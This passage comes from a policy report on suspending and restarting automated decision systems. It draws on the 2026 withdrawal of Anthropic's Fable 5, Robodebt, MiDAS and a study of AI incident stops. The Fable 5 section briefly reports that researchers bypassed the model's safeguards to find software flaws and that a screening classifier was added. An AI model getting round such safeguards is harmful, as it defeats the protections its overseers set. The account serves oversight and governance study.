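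A hospital may not know whose model it is using. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that health organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors. If one of those components became unavailable, the hospital might find out only when another company's product stopped working.

A supplier can also withdraw a model that its customers want to keep. In June 2026, the US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, which left customers with no useful warning.

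The company's other models kept working, so customers could switch to those. But a customer that had tested its work only on Fable 5 would have had to choose on Monday morning between using an untested substitute and doing without. The April guidance on model risk would not have helped American banks, because it leaves out generative AI.

The government has not published its directive, so most of what the public knows comes from the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws. The order affected customers the same way that evening whether or not it was justified.

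Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1, when Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access was back. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. Two customers of the same model could therefore have had outages of different lengths because of a purchasing choice neither had considered a risk.

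The product that returned was also slightly different. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so a company that used Fable 5 to find errors in its own software would now get some of its answers from a weaker model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends validating a medical model again after any material update and keeping a plan for returning to the earlier version. The advice to validate again applies here too, but returning to the earlier version was impossible because it was no longer offered.

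The next withdrawal may affect only some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, most users would keep access under a similar order, but a bank might lose the model for some members of a team.

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. Perez finds that none of the current frameworks provides for halting a model that is already in use. In its proposals after the June episode, Anthropic says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" for the most severe ways around its safeguards, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Those mitigations might include withdrawing the model, but the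 company doesn't say so.

Developers can halt a model, as Anthropic did on the day of the order, but customers have no published statement of what would lead to a halt, how much notice they would get, or what would have to happen before the model could run again. A large customer can ask for some of these terms in its contract, along with continued access to an older version. Small customers mostly have to keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

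### Deciding when the model may run again

Rulebooks contain even less about restarting a model than about stopping one. Perez describes the June restoration as a staged return that depended on evidence, a process that existing AI rules on stopping almost entirely omit.

Canada's OSFI guideline never mentions suspending a model, so it has no explicit rule for restarting one. Under the guideline, a "model approver", who may be a person or a committee, decides whether a model is fit to enter or remain in use. A breach of the limits or a change to the model should prompt an independent review. Together, these provisions suggest that a suspended model returns after a review and with the approver's consent. However, the approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if there are safeguards or if the people involved justify using it.

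Once validators have reported and developers have replied, the model oversight committee must consider what to do next, according to the Central Bank of the UAE. Its options include leaving the model unchanged and using a temporary adjustment while the bank prepares a repair plan, and it must thoroughly justify its decision. This procedure is part of the ordinary validation cycle and doesn't settle whether a chief risk officer who suspended a model alone may also turn it back on alone. The EU's trading rules are clearer, since a program that has disabled itself stays off until a designated person restarts it.

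The evidence for a restart should concern the fault, because the alarm that led to the stop may continue after the fault is fixed. At the invented bank, repairing the income field would cut automatic refusals only from 200 a day to 192. Because of the downturn, that would still be 48% of applicants, far above the 40% limit, and the population stability index would probably stay red too. If the policy kept the model off until every measure was green, a sound model could stay off for a year. The bank should set a temporary limit that suits the downturn, with an expiry date so that nobody forgets it.

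The bank can first use the saved records to test the repaired model, rescoring the original applications of people whom the faulty model wrongly refused. The repaired model should approve them. Passing this test shows only that the known fault is gone, and the repair may have broken something else. The bank can then run the model silently, scoring new applications while the fallback makes the decisions. Finlayson and colleagues recommend silent running before a hospital uses a model in a new setting, and it is equally suitable for a restart.

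The smaller the fault the bank wants to rule out, the longer the silent run should last. The original fault affected at least 2% of applicants. If it were still there, the chance of seeing no mismatched incomes in 150 applications would be about 5%, so less than half a day is enough. If the repair had worked for only nine in ten of the affected applicants, the remaining fault would affect 0.2% of all applicants, and the bank would need about 1,500 clean applications, or nearly four days, to be equally sure of ruling it out. A fault that small would wrongly refuse fewer than one person a day. Since the fallback costs $10,000 a day, the bank could reasonably restart the model after a day or two and keep comparing incomes while it runs.

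On the earlier figures, the bank should stop the model when the chance of a fault is above 20%. If it restarted the model as soon as the chance fell below 20%, a few odd files could switch the model off and on several times in a week. Each switch means rerouting applications and retraining the people who handle them. A lower cut-off for restarting, such as 5%, would avoid most of this switching, and the silent run makes that cut-off easy to reach.

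It is less clear whether the person who stopped the model should decide when it returns. That person usually knows the evidence best, but a validator who ordered a stop may be slow to admit a false alarm, or may allow a restart too early if the head of lending keeps complaining. The model's owner gains the most from a restart and suffers little of the harm if the fault remains.

The rule for restarting a model should depend on what the check finds. If staff find no fault and nobody has changed the model, the person who stopped it should be able to lift the suspension at once, with a written reason. People are also more willing to stop a model when they can quickly undo a mistaken stop. If staff do find a fault, the repaired model is in effect a new version. Someone who neither ordered the stop nor made the repair should test it, and whoever normally approves models should decide whether it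 may run again. The owner can set out what each day of delay costs and ask for a restart, but should not be able to order one.

The approver can also bring the model back gradually. The bank might give it a tenth of the applications on the first day and half on the third, with loan officers still reading every refusal, and restore the rest after a week without mismatches. The approval should name the person who may stop the model again during that week without calling another meeting.

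## Harm that continued after it was reported, and how often systems are stopped

Knight Capital's faulty program ran for about 45 minutes, but two government systems kept making false claims against people for years, long after others had reported the problem. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients based on an unreliable calculation, and Michigan's MiDAS software accused unemployed people of fraud. Banks rarely publish who knew about a faulty model and when, but inquiries, auditors and courts have made much of this record public in these two cases.

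### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's banking supervisor, the scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, so the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

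Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. The student appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and receives a demand for repayment. The method works for people with steady pay, which people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't have.

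Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. In earlier years, staff had reviewed by hand some of the files that didn't match tax records, according to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that the calculation was wrong. Those who couldn't might lose part of their current benefits or tax refund, and those who didn't respond heard from debt collectors. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on income averaging alone.

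Warnings reached people who could have acted on them throughout those years:

| Date | Warning | Who could have acted | How much longer averaging ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2015 | Social Services thinks the plan needs a new law | Both departments, before launch | The whole scheme |
| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism | Ministers and Human Services | About 35 months |
| July 2017 | Tax office questions the use of its data, and a barrister calls averaging unlawful | Human Services | About 28 months |
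| August 2018 | Outside lawyers advise Social Services | Social Services, by telling Human Services | About 15 months |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General finds no proper legal basis | Human Services | About 2 months |

Officials overcame the earliest warning by lying. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that in 2015 a senior Human Services official told Social Services staff that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would be central. The equivalent at a bank would be the head of lending falsely assuring validators that the credit model doesn't use income.

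In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a Social Services official had left the department's 2014 legal advice out of its first reply to the Ombudsman and knowingly made misleading statements in the second. The Commission found that two officials, including this one, had engaged in seriously corrupt conduct. It did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal court.

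The Ombudsman's report then made matters worse by not discussing whether averaging was legal. A royal commission later concluded that this silence "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. An outside review that leaves out the main question can do more harm than no review, because defenders of the system can cite it.

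In July 2017 the tax office, which supplied the scheme's data, objected to how Human Services was using it. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a tax office director who wanted an urgent discussion of that use and otherwise asked Human Services to "cease and desist". The tax office may have been able to halt the scheme by withholding the data. In the same month, a barrister told a conference that averaging was unlawful. The general counsel of Human Services was in the audience and passed a summary to the head of the department, who had the power to stop the scheme. The warning had reached the right person, as an escalation procedure is supposed to ensure, but averaging continued for more than two years.

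Each department later kept important legal advice from the other. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says that Social Services received outside legal advice in August 2018 but did not urgently pass it on. A year later, Human Services asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaging. Human Services waited six weeks before telling Social Services.

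Accounts differ on what ended the scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a government with an obvious interest in blaming its predecessor, says that Robodebt ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. But the court set aside the debt in that case on November 27, 2019, and Perez notes that the government had by then already stopped raising debts by the method. The court's order settled the matter publicly, but the scheme most likely ended because the Solicitor-General's opinion and the pending lawsuit had together made it impossible to defend.

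There were more than 500,000 victims, according to the statement. If they were spread evenly over the 38 months from the online launch to November 2019, there would be about 13,000 a month, and nearly 200,000 in total after the outside advice of August 2018. The monthly numbers varied, so this is only a rough estimate of the harm that prompt disclosure might have prevented. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

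Ministers and the head of Human Services could have stopped averaging on any day without waiting for a meeting, so a faster committee would not have helped much. They also wanted the savings. The bodies without that interest could only investigate, advise, or overturn one person's debt at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists four of them, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, that the commissioner found ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". People outside the business could see the harm but lacked the power to stop it, an arrangement the Adobe essay criticised in companies.

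The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about making sure the right people hear about problems. It recommended that departments finish draft legal advice or record within three months why they decided not to, that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that senior staff be told about tribunal cases that raise significant legal problems. It also recommended that the government consider a body with power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions.

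None of the 57 recommendations specifies who may suspend an automated system. The closest is a rule that the benefits agency should normally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. Each objection would then pause collection of that person's debt, and with a system as bad as Robodebt, thousands of these pauses could have had nearly the same effect as a suspension. The rule would not protect people who pay because they assume the government must be right.

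### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013–2015

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency used MiDAS for automated fraud assessments from 2013 to 2015, and that people accused of fraud had to prove their innocence. Some faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars, and wrong findings led to bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown.

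The accused people were the first to know of the problem, but they had no power over the software. Lawyers and local journalists took up their complaints. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In banking terms this was a restriction, since MiDAS kept running but could no longer make a fraud finding alone. The state's auditor general reported on the system in April 2016 and told the agency to explain its accusations to people better. The agency had already announced the most important change by then, so the report cannot have prompted it, though the auditors' presence may have helped.

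The agency then reviewed its old decisions, starting with findings that the software had made without human involvement. At the end of 2016 it reported that 93% of 22,427 such cases were wrong. By May 2017 it was working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases it had reviewed that year. If the same rate held for the rest, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings were unsound. A reversal overturns the fraud finding that led to the penalties, but it doesn't prove that the person was owed every payment, because someone can receive too much money through an honest mistake.

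Both rates are far above any in the invented bank example, where 8 of 200 daily refusals are wrong. At an error rate of 93%, an agency that reopened ten randomly chosen files would almost certainly have found at least seven bad ones. At 47.5%, the chance of finding no errors in ten files is about one in 600. A clerk could therefore have found Michigan's problem in a day if someone had asked for the check and been willing to act on the result.

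Compensation took much longer. In 2022, seven years after the agency said it would add human checks, the state's supreme court ruled that the accused could seek damages, and later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class action.

MiDAS remained in use after all this, and in December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described replacing its old system as a plan. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, reports that an audit found the agency relied heavily on MiDAS to detect fraud and hadn't programmed it correctly. The agency now made the opposite mistake, setting penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, and may have missed $840 million. A restriction had limited one kind of harm without repairing the system, and the agency had no substitute ready.

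Robodebt and MiDAS worked largely by fixed rules, so the American bank guidance of 2026 would probably not count them as models. A benefits agency that adopted the guidance's definition could leave systems like these off its inventory, without an owner, a validator or monitoring limits. Researchers who study harm from automated decisions usually use a broader definition, and the incident database that Perez used includes Robodebt.

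### How often anything stops a harmful system

Two notorious cases can't show whether harmful systems are typically slow to be stopped. Besides surveying AI rules, Perez tried to measure how often harmful systems are interrupted, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents since 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the remaining 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports.

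The models had to decide whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213:

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **No stop** | **972** | **80%** |
| Someone could have stopped it but didn't | 340 | 28% |
| Legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
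| Technology was missing | 126 | 10% |
| **Stopped** | **241** | **20%** |
| By a private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6% |
| By a government agency's order | 58 | 5% |
| By a court order | 41 | 3% |
| By an infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company | 34 | 3% |
| By a technical stop built into the system | 32 | 3% |

Built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch, account for only 13% of the stops. In most of the others, people used authority they held to stop the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The regulator had clear legal power to act on preliminary evidence, which few people in this report's other cases had.

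The 80% figure includes systems that were withdrawn after the harm was complete, which the coding rules don't count as a stop, so it isn't the share of harmful systems that stayed in use. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because nothing interrupted the collision. A car crash is likewise over before anyone can intervene. The most relevant number for a bank would be the share of systems that kept making harmful decisions for weeks, but the published counts don't report it separately.

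Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Of the 632 cases in which a stop was possible but absent, authority to stop the system was missing in 506, or 80%. The paper's example is COMPAS, software that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities, and defendants challenged it, but nobody had set up a body to review or withdraw it.

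Authority was the missing element in 92% of these cases when the harm was economic and 90% when it was societal, but only 20% when it was physical. This fits the other evidence on decision models, which engineers can usually disconnect easily. A car that can't recognise a lorry, however, needs better technology to stop in time. Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

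### How far to trust the figures

More than half of the 506 cases may have little to do with decision models. Perez told the coders to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in the law, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. That is reasonable for deepfakes, but it means the coding instructions partly determined the result. The rule appears in Claude's explanations for 331 of the 506 cases, in Codex's for 322, and in both for 249. If those 249 cases are excluded, authority is the missing element in 67% of the rest. If all 331 of Claude's are excluded, the figure is 58%. The results still support the explanation "authority, not technology", but in a modest majority of cases rather than four in five.

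A more basic difficulty is that "missing authority" is ambiguous. If a company could have shut down its own system but no law required it to, one coder may decide that a stop was available but unused, and another that nobody had the authority to make the company act. The two models' codes differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. When no other rule settled a disagreement, Perez chose "available but unused", which is more cautious because it weakens the paper's argument.

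The invented bank would probably fall in the group of 340, because its committee could have suspended the credit model at any meeting. The coding wouldn't show that the validators who first saw the problem had no such power. The 506 cases are mostly about whether anyone could compel a stop from outside. How a firm divides reporting and stopping internally is a separate matter, so the study doesn't prove that firms give stop authority to the wrong employee.

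The coding is also more reliable for some questions than others. The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents and on what stopped the system in 80%, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most answers are the same, so a standard correction scores chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. The feasibility coding scored 0.32. The coding of what stopped the system scored 0.77 on a fresh sample while Perez was refining the instructions, but 0.46 on the full set, evidently because the instructions worked less well on a wider variety of cases.

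Agreement between two models doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of 5. He chose hard cases deliberately, so this error rate of about one in five is too high for the whole set. The main result is more reliable than these problems suggest. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and Perez did not correct, 83% had no stop. If Perez had settled every doubtful case the other way, the overall figure would have risen to about 86%.

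Perez counts Robodebt among the 41 stops by court order, but a coder could just as well have attributed it to the government's own decision or to the Solicitor-General. Recoding one case would barely change the totals. However, many of the 241 stops probably also had several causes, which a single code can't record.

The largest limitation is that the database contains only incidents that someone reported publicly. Half of its contents are from about 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported than quiet ones. If the invented bank suspended its credit model two days after a breach, no journalist would write about it, and the incident would never count as a stop. Outsiders might also not notice if the bank left the model on for a year. The study therefore doesn't show what happens inside model risk committees, and 80% is not an estimate of how often banks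 fail to stop a faulty model. The actual rate could be much lower or, for faults that nobody detects, higher.

### Who ends public systems, and why

Redden and colleagues searched for automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They found 61, including 32 in policing and law and 12 used to detect fraud in welfare and benefits. Only 31 had been in full use. Agencies dropped another 12 during development or after a pilot, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

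Most cancellations had several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Factor in the decision | Systems out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical or investigative reporting. The top row suggests that agencies often notice for themselves when a system doesn't work, but their own doubts seem to be most useful before launch, when cancelling is easy and nobody has to admit to having harmed anyone. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had outside researchers evaluate a predictive policing system during its trial and decided against using it,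 partly because of what they found.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) traced 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, whether or not they succeeded. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places, and 16 were still in use. In most of the 24 cases, an organisation that built or used the system chose to end it. Decisions forced by a court or regulator took significantly longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement.

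A voluntary decision to stop a system may still follow outside pressure. Oregon's human services department had been working on a child welfare screening tool for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story and a US senator began asking questions. Within two weeks, the department decided to drop the tool, although the software had not changed. The department had the power to stop all along. In the terms of the earlier cut-off formula, publicity made the owner bear much more of the harm of continuing.

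Some owners repair a system instead. After outside tests of its sepsis model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Johnson and colleagues treat repair as an alternative to abandonment. That is true for a model with a technical fault, but better averaging would not have fixed Robodebt, because the fault was the use of averaging itself.

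The share of campaigns that succeeded, 24 out of 40, isn't comparable with the 20% of incidents with a stop in Perez's data. Johnson and colleagues picked well-documented cases with an organised campaign, and they count a system as abandoned even if its owner gave it up years after the harm. Redden and colleagues included only systems that had been cancelled or paused, so their work can't give a success rate. Both groups also relied mainly on public sources, which rarely record cases where a manager quietly asked for a stop and was refused.

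Consumer products such as chatbots were shut down sooner than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them, according to Johnson and colleagues. Chatbot users can post a screenshot of a bad answer, but a refused loan applicant sees only a letter, can't compare it with anyone else's, and may never learn that a model was involved. Outside pressure therefore probably wouldn't work well against the invented bank's fault. If the fault lasted 35 months, as averaging did after heavy public criticism began, the bank would wrongly refuse about 8,500 people. With quarterly committee meetings the figure was 684, so even a slow internal process is likely to stop a fault sooner than the newspapers or the courts would.

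Systems that other work depends on are also harder to stop. Arkansas used an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, and many lost a great deal of help. One of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by nurses. Turning it off took about three years and a court ruling, and officials then had to rush to set up a new process and train people to run it. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners prepare and budget for a back-up while the algorithm is still working, as a bank must before it can suspend a credit model.

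Owners who stop using a system seldom correct the decisions it has already made. In most cases where an algorithm had been used, Johnson and colleagues found that the owner did not review its past results. Companies did not reread the job applications their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. Britain and Michigan were exceptions. Britain replaced the exam grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments, and Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, although one to four years after the accusations. In Arkansas, three people who had sued shared a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others whose care the same algorithm had cut received nothing.
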